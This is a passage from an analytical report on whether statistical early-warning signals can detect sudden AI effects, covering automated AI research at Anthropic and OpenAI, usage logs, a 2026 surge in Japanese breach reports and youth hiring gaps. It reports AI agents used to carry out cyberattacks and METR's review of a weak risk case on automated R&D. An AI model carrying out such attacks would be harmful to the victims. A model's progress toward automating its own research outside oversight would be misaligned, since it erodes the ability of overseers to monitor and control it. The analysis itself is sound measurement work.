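Here x is the distance from the resting state, and φ is the share of that distance remaining one step later. φ is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive values of x. Each step multiplies the old variance V by φ² and adds the variance of a new shock, σ². The variance settles where V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

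| φ | Steps until half of a shock has faded | Variance if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the shocks haven't changed. An analyst therefore calculates the autocorrelation and the variance over a moving window and checks whether both are rising.

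This method works only if the system has a resting state and something gradually weakens its return to that state. The weakening has to be slow compared with the recovery, and the shocks have to stay small and about equal in size. A large enough shock can push the system out of its resting state without warning, even when its recovery is still strong. The method also needs a lot of data. When φ is 0.9, a hundred readings contain about as much information about the variance as ten or eleven independent ones.

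Much of the early evidence for warning signals came from historical records of systems that had tipped. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed why such records can mislead. They simulated systems whose stability never changed, a few of which collapsed by chance after an unlucky run of shocks. The usual warning signals appeared before these collapses far more often than they should have, because a system that collapses by chance must first drift a long way from its resting state, which looks like slow recovery. Searching for warning signals only in the months before the AI speed-up of 2024 would introduce the same selection bias.

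### Do AI series have a resting state?

Benchmark scores keep rising, so they have no stable level to return to after a disturbance. An analyst could measure deviations from the trend line instead, but there is no reason to expect models to scatter more widely around it before someone invents a new training method. The arrival of reasoning models was more like an external shock than a gradual loss of stability. Epoch AI's search for the 2024 break also used only 17 record-setting models, too few to estimate autocorrelation well, let alone detect a change in it.

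Usage logs can supply daily readings, but growth alone can raise their variance and look like a warning sign. If the standard deviation of a service's daily use is 5 percent of the mean, it is 5,000 at 100,000 conversations a day and 10,000 at 200,000. The variance therefore quadruples, about as much as it does when the autocorrelation φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Taking logarithms removes this effect of growth, but holidays, product launches and new classifiers can still change the autocorrelation.

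Employment comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it usually recovers after a recession and the monthly record is long. However, its departures from trend already last many months, so φ has little room to rise. Also, if firms stop hiring graduates because software has improved, the cause lies outside the labour market, so earlier fluctuations in employment may not contain any sign of it.

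The theory fits a research feedback loop better. Suppose each extra point of AI progress in one quarter helps researchers make r extra points in the next. One lucky point then leads to r more, then r², and so on. The total is 2 points if r is 0.5 and 10 points if r is 0.9, and it grows without limit once r reaches 1. Here r has the same role as φ, so the pace of progress should take longer to return to normal after a lucky quarter as the loop gets closer to sustaining itself.

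In practice, noise would hide this warning sign. A quarter's progress is the difference between two scores, and if each score has an error of 2 points, the difference has an error of 2.8. Actual progress on the public ECI is only about 3.5 points a quarter. A score that is too high also makes one quarter's gain look too large and the next too small, which lowers the measured autocorrelation when the analyst is looking for a rise. Measuring the parts of the loop directly is more promising.

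### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast research

A *leading indicator* is a quantity that tends to change before the outcome of interest does. Capability scores aren't a leading indicator of research speed, because they reflect a speed-up only after the gains are built into a model (METR, July 2026). Earlier signs have to come from research inputs, such as labour, code and experiments, but these can grow much faster than progress does.

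Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend five weeks writing code and five on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. AI speeds up only the coding.

| Coding speed | Weeks of coding | Other weeks | Total weeks | Project speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0× |
| 2× | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.3× |
| 8× | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.8× |
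| 100× | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 | 2.0× |

Even instant coding could only double the speed of the project. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Researchers can partly get around the limit by switching to projects that need more code and less of everything else.

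Computing power also limits progress, because faster researchers still share the same chips. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold. If progress is proportional to labour raised to some exponent, this estimate implies an exponent of about 0.4. Making researchers four times as productive would then speed up progress 1.7-fold, and doubling the pace would require them to be almost six times as productive. Anthropic also estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace.

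### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Faster growth in computing power could be an early sign of faster progress, but a company's total doesn't show how its chips are used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example from August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but the total hardly changed because about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. Similarly, a breakdown of training compute, unlike a total, might have shown the growing use of reinforcement learning in 2024.

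Even a perfect record of training compute would probably have given no warning of the more recent acceleration at Anthropic, because METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it.

Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run them. Chip rental prices had been falling by about 30 percent a year, then rose by about 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Popular coding products could have caused the rise without any change in the speed of research. The rise also came after October 2025, when METR's period of faster progress at Anthropic begins.

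Improvements in *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of computing power needed for a given result, could reveal faster research before the next large model appears. But AI companies keep most of their records secret, and the public can't see Anthropic's, although METR has.

One public substitute is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. By some measures, the contestants train it 700 times as efficiently as OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. METR (2026) found in April that an AI agent shared credit with a person for each of four records set between late 2025 and early 2026. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this kind of work, and the agents' contributions looked fairly shallow.

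METR then tested general-purpose models on the contest, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. It measured each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget beyond which a person would achieve more than the model for the same money. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, with horizons of up to about $3,000, enough to pay for an improvement of just over 1 percent at the human rate.

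A rising expenditure horizon would be a useful warning because it measures AI's contribution to research rather than the resulting model. Its main weakness is that it covers only agents working alone, while most of the current benefit may come from agents helping people. A developer could also have trained its model on the contest, which would inflate the result. The agents set their first records at about the same time as the acceleration at Anthropic, so the contest gave little or no advance notice.

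### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Infobae reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work and took some part in more than 90 percent. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude had led almost none at the start of the year.

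This kind of share can rise even if no human work is automated. Suppose researchers lead 100 tasks, and cheap Claude agents then take on 35 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, but the researchers have as much to do as before. Weighting tasks by importance would reduce this problem, but someone at the company would have to judge how important each task is.

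The index also rose too late to serve as a warning of the first phase of Anthropic's acceleration, in late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part. Infobae reports that by October 2026 METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. The index may therefore be more useful for the next phase. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on less than a year of growth, and OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort as the easier ones are automated.

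OpenAI reports that agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours than its people until June 2026, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but available computing power had grown too, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

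Agent hours are hard to interpret. Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. If the same were true at OpenAI, and its count included waiting time, 3.1 agent days would contain about 0.6 days of activity. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. A rise in the share of long tasks completed without help would be better evidence of a developing loop than another rise in hours.

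Code output may have risen earlier. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, code per contributor is flat from 2021 to 2024, rises in 2025 and climbs more steeply in 2026, to about eight times its 2021–2024 level. Anthropic acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers on the ten-week project still need five weeks for everything besides coding, they can finish at most twice as many projects, so eight times the code means at least four times as much code per project. Some of the extra code may be valuable, but some is probably longer than it needs to be or does things that weren't worth coding by hand.

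An indicator can also change before a shift without causing it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. By then, code output had been rising for a year.

None of these measures could have warned of the speed-up in 2024. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers real help. The argument relies on anecdotes, but METR's experiments also found no early benefit from these tools.

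### Timing developers with and without AI

An experiment can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes over time. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

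METR began a larger trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18 percent for the returning developers (from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). Both ranges include zero, so AI could have had no effect on either group's task times.

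METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

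Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time needed by 5 percent on six of them and by 80 percent on the other four. The average saving is 35 percent, but if the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5 percent. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because developers will hold back more tasks. This kind of experiment could therefore miss a sudden rise in usefulness as it happens, although more frequent refusals would be a sign that developers value the tools more.

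Agents have also made time harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs and then can't say how long the original task took. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and observational data. Its results so far come from open-source developers rather than AI researchers. The February update also appeared about four months after Anthropic's acceleration began, so the results gave no warning of it.

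### Asking the staff

Surveys are quick, and they can cover models that only employees have used. Todd reports that in February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher felt twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that a March survey of 130 employees gave a median of four times, though Anthropic believes the true figure is lower. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

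If employees always exaggerated by the same factor, the trend would still be informative. The reported gain rose sixfold from February to October. But the surveys used different groups and methods, and the October polls were informal. The reports also came after progress at Anthropic had begun to speed up.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the fourfold figure. Its low-confidence estimate was about 1.55, meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast at everything. The misjudgement in METR's first trial isn't large enough to explain the gap between 4 and 1.55. Developers in that trial thought tasks took 80 percent of the usual time when they took 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Correcting a fourfold gain for the same error gives about 2.7,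 which is still well above 1.55.

How researchers interpret the question may explain some of the rest. A researcher who can make ten times as many charts in the same time may report a tenfold gain, even if most of the extra charts have little value. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the person's team. Redwood Research nevertheless thinks careful surveys are among the best ways to measure AI's effect on researchers, and wants Anthropic to publish more about how it conducts its own.

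A badly designed survey can also give false reassurance. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Todd reports that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, the survey would miss a view held by 10 percent of staff nearly one time in five.

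In its original review, discussed publicly in May, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It asked Anthropic to improve its surveys and to report measures that would give earlier warning.

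METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large speed-up before full automation. A question about replacing researchers can't detect such a speed-up. Staff told METR that Anthropic's later speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and every employee could have truthfully answered no to that question during it.

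## What do records of AI use and misuse reveal about sudden effects?

Most signs of faster AI research come from inside a few companies. Effects on everyone else should appear in records of how people use AI and how attackers misuse it. Usage records can date a change to the hour, but its cause may be a new product feature or a different group of users. Attack records from the autumn of 2026 contain a much larger sudden shift, which is easy to detect but hard to attribute to AI.

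### How conversations become statistics

AI companies use their own models to turn private conversations into statistics. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and has Claude answer fixed questions about the anonymised text, such as which work task it resembles and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check Claude's answers against the conversations.

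The index separates *automation*, in which a person hands Claude a task and gives little further input, from *augmentation*, in which the person learns from Claude or works through the task with it. Asking Claude to translate a document is automation, while asking it to explain a concept is augmentation.

The January 2026 edition used a million chats and a million requests from businesses' software, all from November 2025, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. With a million chats, the standard error of a 32 percent share is only about 0.05 percentage points.

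Regular cycles are far larger than that. In the June edition's daily data, Anthropic found that personal conversations rise from around 35 percent of the total on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. An analyst has to remove such cycles before looking for a break.

Other records have different limitations. OpenAI's Signals data omit business accounts, so people who switch to a business account would seem to have stopped using ChatGPT for work. OpenRouter's data can show users switching from one developer's models to another's, but the totals could change overnight if one large app started sending its requests through the service. Surveys of businesses can include firms that don't use AI, but if a survey asks only whether a firm uses AI, a firm that tries it on one task counts the same as a firm that automates a department.

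### A trend that reversed in three months

Between January and August 2025, the share of Claude chats in which people gave an instruction and took the result with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27 to 39 percent. Anthropic considered the rise notable because it suggested that people were delegating whole tasks as models improved. Extending the rise in a straight line would have given 44 percent by November, but the share fell to 32 percent.

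The average rise was 1.7 points a month between the first two readings, but 0.5 between the first and last. Anthropic concluded that the trend was still towards automation but that the August spike had made it look faster than it was. Sampling error is far too small to explain the reversal. Anthropic suggests that file creation and memory between conversations, which Claude gained during those months, may have encouraged people to work with it more collaboratively.

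The product can affect behaviour more than the model does. In the June edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in its chat and office products. Claude Code runs the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points when both used Sonnet, a mid-range model. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, compared with a single prompt in Claude Code. If many writers switched products in one month, recorded delegation would rise suddenly even though no model had improved.

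A changing mix of users can have a similar effect. The Decoder reports that experienced users are 8.7 percentage points less likely than newcomers to simply give Claude an instruction. If newcomers went from 30 to 70 percent of users, the share of such chats would rise by about 3.5 points without anyone changing their habits. That is half as much as this share fell between August and November 2025.

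Work can also move from one data series to another. Tasks mostly related to coding fell from 40 percent of Claude chats in March 2025 to 34 percent in November. Among requests from business software, they rose from 44 to 46 percent between August and November. The Decoder writes that coding was increasingly moving to business software. An analyst who saw only the chats might have concluded that people were losing interest in coding with AI.

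A new classifier can create a jump on the day it is introduced. Suppose that 30 percent of conversations involve coding. An old classifier recognises 80 percent of them and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as coding, so the measured share is 27.5 percent. A new one recognises 95 percent and makes the same number of wrong labels, so the measured share rises to 32 percent. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would reveal the 4.5-point difference. Analysts can address the other problems by following the same users over time and comparing them within one product.

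### Why gradual improvement can bring sudden adoption

Some sudden changes in use are real even though AI improves smoothly. A firm has a reason to switch when AI becomes cheaper than its staff, counting the cost of AI's mistakes. The cost of a task done with AI is

cost = c + v + (1 − p)r

A firm can pay staff w to do a task, or it can pay c to run the AI, v to check its work and r to fix any failure. Using the AI saves money once its success rate p exceeds 1 − (w − c − v)/r.

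Suppose an insurer pays staff $20 to process a claim. An AI system costs $1 per claim, plus $4 to check its work, so it saves $15 when it succeeds. A failed claim costs another $30, because an employee has to redo it and the insurer has to compensate the customer. The threshold success rate is therefore 1 − 15/30, or 50 percent.

In the table, the success rate rises by ten percentage points a year. The last two columns give the share of insurers that would save money by switching. In both, the insurers' thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points if the firms are similar and 20 points if they are varied.

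| Year | Success rate | Cost per claim with AI | Similar firms | Varied firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | $24.50 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 1 | 45% | $21.50 | 16% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | $18.50 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | $15.50 | 99.9% | 77% |

The cost falls by $3 every year, but most of the similar firms reach their threshold within the same year, while the varied firms adopt gradually. A smooth capability trend therefore leads to a sudden effect only if many users have similar thresholds. In practice, firms also need time to test a system and retrain staff, which spreads adoption out further.

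The date of the switch is hard to predict from outside because it depends on costs that usage logs don't contain. If fixing a failure cost $20 instead of $30, the threshold would be 25 percent, and if it cost $60, the threshold would be 75 percent. A success rate rising ten points a year would take five years to get from the lower threshold to the higher one. Anthropic estimates Claude's success rates, but it can't tell from a chat what a mistake later cost the user.

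These costs can be large. iAfrica reports that accounting for errors and checking reduced an estimate of AI's annual boost to labour productivity from 1.8 percent to between 1 and 1.2 percent. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything their AI agents produced would take the company's non-technical employees half the working week. A tool that makes checking easier could therefore set off a wave of adoption even if models don't improve. In the insurer's case, cutting the cost of checking from $4 to $1 would lower the threshold from 50 to 40 percent and bring the switch forward by a year.

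### The break in Japan's breach reports

Japan's records of data breaches contain one of the clearest breaks in any AI-related series. The counts below cover breaches through unauthorised access and come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports with over 1 million people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
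| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the April to June average and five times the September rate. At September's rate, 16 days would have brought about 162 reports. If reports arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 13, so the actual count was more than 50 standard deviations above that. Earlier growth explains little of the difference, because the count rose by 29 percent from August to September, and another such rise would have given about 200 reports in those 16 days.

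A slower rise preceded the October surge. The spring average of 171 reports a month was already well above the previous fiscal year's average of 105, calculated from the total of 1,256 in *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com. This rise would have been hard to see in a count of breaches from all causes. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, by Jiji Press, shows that reports of all breaches fell from 21,007 to 19,417 that year, when they averaged about 1,600 a month. The increase in unauthorised access between May and September 2026 would have raised that monthly average by less than 10 percent.

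The October figures are preliminary, and companies must report suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones. In 24 percent of the October reports, the company did not yet know how many people were affected, compared with 6 percent in spring. Some companies may have begun reporting suspicions sooner. But even without the reports that lacked this number in both periods, the October rate is more than seven times the spring rate.

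The dates are also imprecise. Companies have three to five days to report a breach after they discover it, and the break-in may have happened much earlier. Heavy news coverage of attacks could lead companies to search their systems and find old break-ins, which would then appear in the count as new ones.

### One attack can produce hundreds of reports

Reports don't arrive independently, because many companies share suppliers. When an attacker breaks into a supplier, the commission may receive a report from the supplier and another from each affected client. If every attack led to 25 reports, the standard deviation for 16 days would be about 64 instead of 13, and the October count would still be ten standard deviations above the expected count. But a single attack on a supplier with 700 clients could account for the entire excess.

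Attacks on that scale do occur. Jiji Press reports in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) that a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

Company announcements are similarly clustered. ASCII.jp's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) includes 85 announcements from listed companies and their subsidiaries for the week of 2 to 8 November, but only 14 for the following five days. Of the 85, 56 involved the same email service. Someone who looked only at these two periods might have reported a surge in attacks followed by a collapse.

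A separate count by the MM Research Institute suggests that the rise was real but smaller. The institute recorded 193 incidents in October, about 2.4 times September's total, according to TRT Haber's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The commission's daily rate, by comparison, rose fivefold. The institute's count rose again in November, to 237. Cloud service providers accounted for 52 of those incidents, after fewer than ten a month until the summer. Without those 52, the November total would still be more than twice September's, although some of the remaining cases may involve the providers' customers.

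### Was AI the cause?

The Japanese counts don't record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches are thought to have involved it, but Japan's national cyber office described AI use only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

Comparing countries helps, because attackers can use the same AI tools everywhere. TRT Haber cites analyst David Gibson, who found that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43 percent more in October. Japan's figure almost tripled relative to the American one. A worldwide fall in the cost of attacks can't explain that change alone. Japanese companies may have had more unrepaired weaknesses or depended more on a few suppliers. AI could also have removed a language barrier that used to protect them.

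Breach reports also rose sharply in South Korea. HeadTopics' *AI 해킹 확산에 개인정보 유출 신고 1,019건…작년 두 배 넘어* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 1,019 from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, or 2.7 times as many per month. The regulator links the rise to AI-assisted hacking but says that attacks on suppliers and contractors also inflated the count. In the public sector, the main cause of breaches was staff error or misconduct, most often documents sent to the wrong person or posted publicly.

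Investigators in the United Kingdom have more direct evidence of AI's role, but they have not published a matching count. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency named the software involved, including Artex, a system that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The software was originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. The NCSC's published annual figures don't cover the rise because they end on 31 August. For the year to that date, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 1,831 reports, 337 of which needed the agency's support.

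The NCSC says none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Attacks had become faster and cheaper, partly because of capable open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. This fits the threshold model. Suppose breaking into a small company earns an attacker $300 on average. An attempt that costs $400 isn't worthwhile, but once the cost falls to $200, every similar company becomes a target. Attacks could therefore surge after a gradual fall in cost, without a sudden gain in AI capabilities.

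The tools also affect which attacks are recorded. The NCSC says current AI attack software is noisy and easy to detect, so its figures may include a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones by skilled people. If attackers adopt stealthier software, the recorded number could fall while the true number rises.

AI companies' own misuse reports have a different bias because they include only the cases a company notices on its own service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a 154-page Anthropic report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers who run open models on their own machines would not appear in such a report.

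### Have usage data given advance warning?

None of the usage datasets described here has produced a dated warning of a sudden effect that later occurred. The closest example is Anthropic's forecast that Claude use per person will become equal across US states in two to five years, though Anthropic warns that it can't rule out a much slower pace. From August to November 2025, use grew faster in states where it had been low. Anthropic estimated that each state's gap from equal use, measured in logarithms, shrank to about 77 percent of its size in those three months. At that rate, about an eighth of the gap would remain after two years. The estimate is based on data from two dates, and it is too early to check the forecast.

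Part of the apparent convergence could also be noise. A state whose August figure was too low by chance would tend to rise in November even if its true usage hadn't changed. In a simple comparison of the two dates, that rise would look like catching up.

Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users offers little help in forecasting when sudden effects will occur. Nearly six in ten expected AI to do a larger share of their tasks within a year. The expected increase was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, so the answers don't indicate which occupations might change first. The sample also leaves out people who rarely or never use Claude.

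Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. They report that the share of junior technical positions in its hiring fell as AI agents' hours grew, but the two changes happened together, so neither could have been used to predict the other. It is still unknown whether other firms will follow.

Security agencies warned of attacks in advance, but they relied mainly on what AI could do. Martin (2026) recounts in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said in June 2026 that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The rise that the NCSC later reported began about three months after that warning. The warning was right about the direction and rough timing, but it can't be scored like a statistical forecast because it didn't predict a number of attacks.

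The NCSC's own warning came later, on 3 November, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a possible unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months. Officials pointed to the number of software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. That number may be a useful leading indicator, because AI that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks, but three weeks later the agency dated the start of the rise to September, about two months before Horne's warning.

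## Have jobs or the economy shown a break caused by AI?

Employers in the United States and France have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI can do. The resulting gap between those jobs and others has widened gradually for more than three years, and it is unclear how much of it AI caused. Total employment and output have shown no abrupt break that researchers can attribute to AI.

### Comparing exposed jobs with others

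A fall in employment after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would be weak evidence by itself, because interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic were changing the labour market at the same time. Economists therefore use an *event study*, which compares jobs with high and low exposure to AI before and after a chosen date:

gap(t) = E₁(t)/E₁(0) − E₀(t)/E₀(0)

E₁ is employment in the exposed jobs, and E₀ is employment in the less exposed ones. Month 0 is November 2022. If exposed employment falls from 100 to 95 while the other group grows from 100 to 105, the gap is −10 points. A recession that cuts both groups by the same percentage hardly changes the gap.

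The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe that, but analysts can check whether the two groups grew at similar rates before the date. Even if they did, a later shock unrelated to AI may have hit the exposed jobs harder.

### The gap among young American workers

The best-known event study of AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

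Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Comparing only the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records since 2018, gives a gap of 17.9 points with a standard error of 3.6. Older workers show no comparable gap.

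The shortfall would barely show in national job totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall equals about 1 percent of all jobs. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap has also widened at a fairly steady pace. It reached 15 percent in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19 percent after another 11 months. That is about 5.6 points a year at first and 4.4 points a year since, so young people's employment has not declined faster following the acceleration in AI capabilities. Earlier versions of the study led with 13 percent for July 2025, but they calculated it differently, so comparing it with the new 19 percent would exaggerate the change.

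The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 9.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation in an occupation's conversations with Claude. Use that complements workers had no significant association with their employment. The association with automation also weakens steadily with age. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

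### Did the decline start with ChatGPT?

The two groups did not move together before November 2022. Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, when many people could do them from home. Their position relative to the least exposed jobs rose about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then returned to roughly that level by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 points.

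Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level. This is a reasonable argument that the pandemic does not fully explain the decline, but it does not establish a break at ChatGPT's launch. The decline averaged about 5.4 points a year before the launch and 4.7 points a year after it. A test for a change of slope at that date would therefore show little change, unless the analyst assumed that the earlier decline was a temporary correction.

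ChatGPT's launch is also an imperfect date for the arrival of useful AI. The best score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected better models, but for much of this work, any effect of the models' actual abilities should have come later than the launch.

Critics of the first version proposed other causes, and economists at Google pointed to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). US rates began rising in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT came out, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher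 rates on office work.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a larger difference. It cuts the gap to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, this lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be affecting these occupations because it is good at what people learn through formal education, in which case the control removes part of the effect. The data can't show which interpretation is right, partly because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

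### Hiring can fall long before employment does

The separation rate (layoffs and resignations combined) among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs has fallen since 2022. The gap comes from reduced hiring.

French records show the same pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, combines administrative records with a survey of firms. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap was 20.8 points for this age group and 3.8 points for workers over 50. Young people's hires on all types of contract fell by 22.1 percent in exposed occupations and rose by 1 percent in jobs that require physical presence,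 so firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts.

Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations. Suppose a firm has 1,000 young employees and used to hire 300 and lose 300 each year. If hires fall by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, it hires 216 and loses 231, so its young workforce shrinks by only 15 people, or 1.5 percent, in the first year. A 28 percent fall in hiring therefore hardly changes employment at first. The French 28 percent and the American 19 percent are not comparable, because the first measures hires and the second measures jobs.

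The French survey covered about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which used AI intensively. Hiring of young people fared worse at the intensive users than at other firms, but total employment did not differ significantly. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared, so it can't show that firms adopted AI before the gap began.

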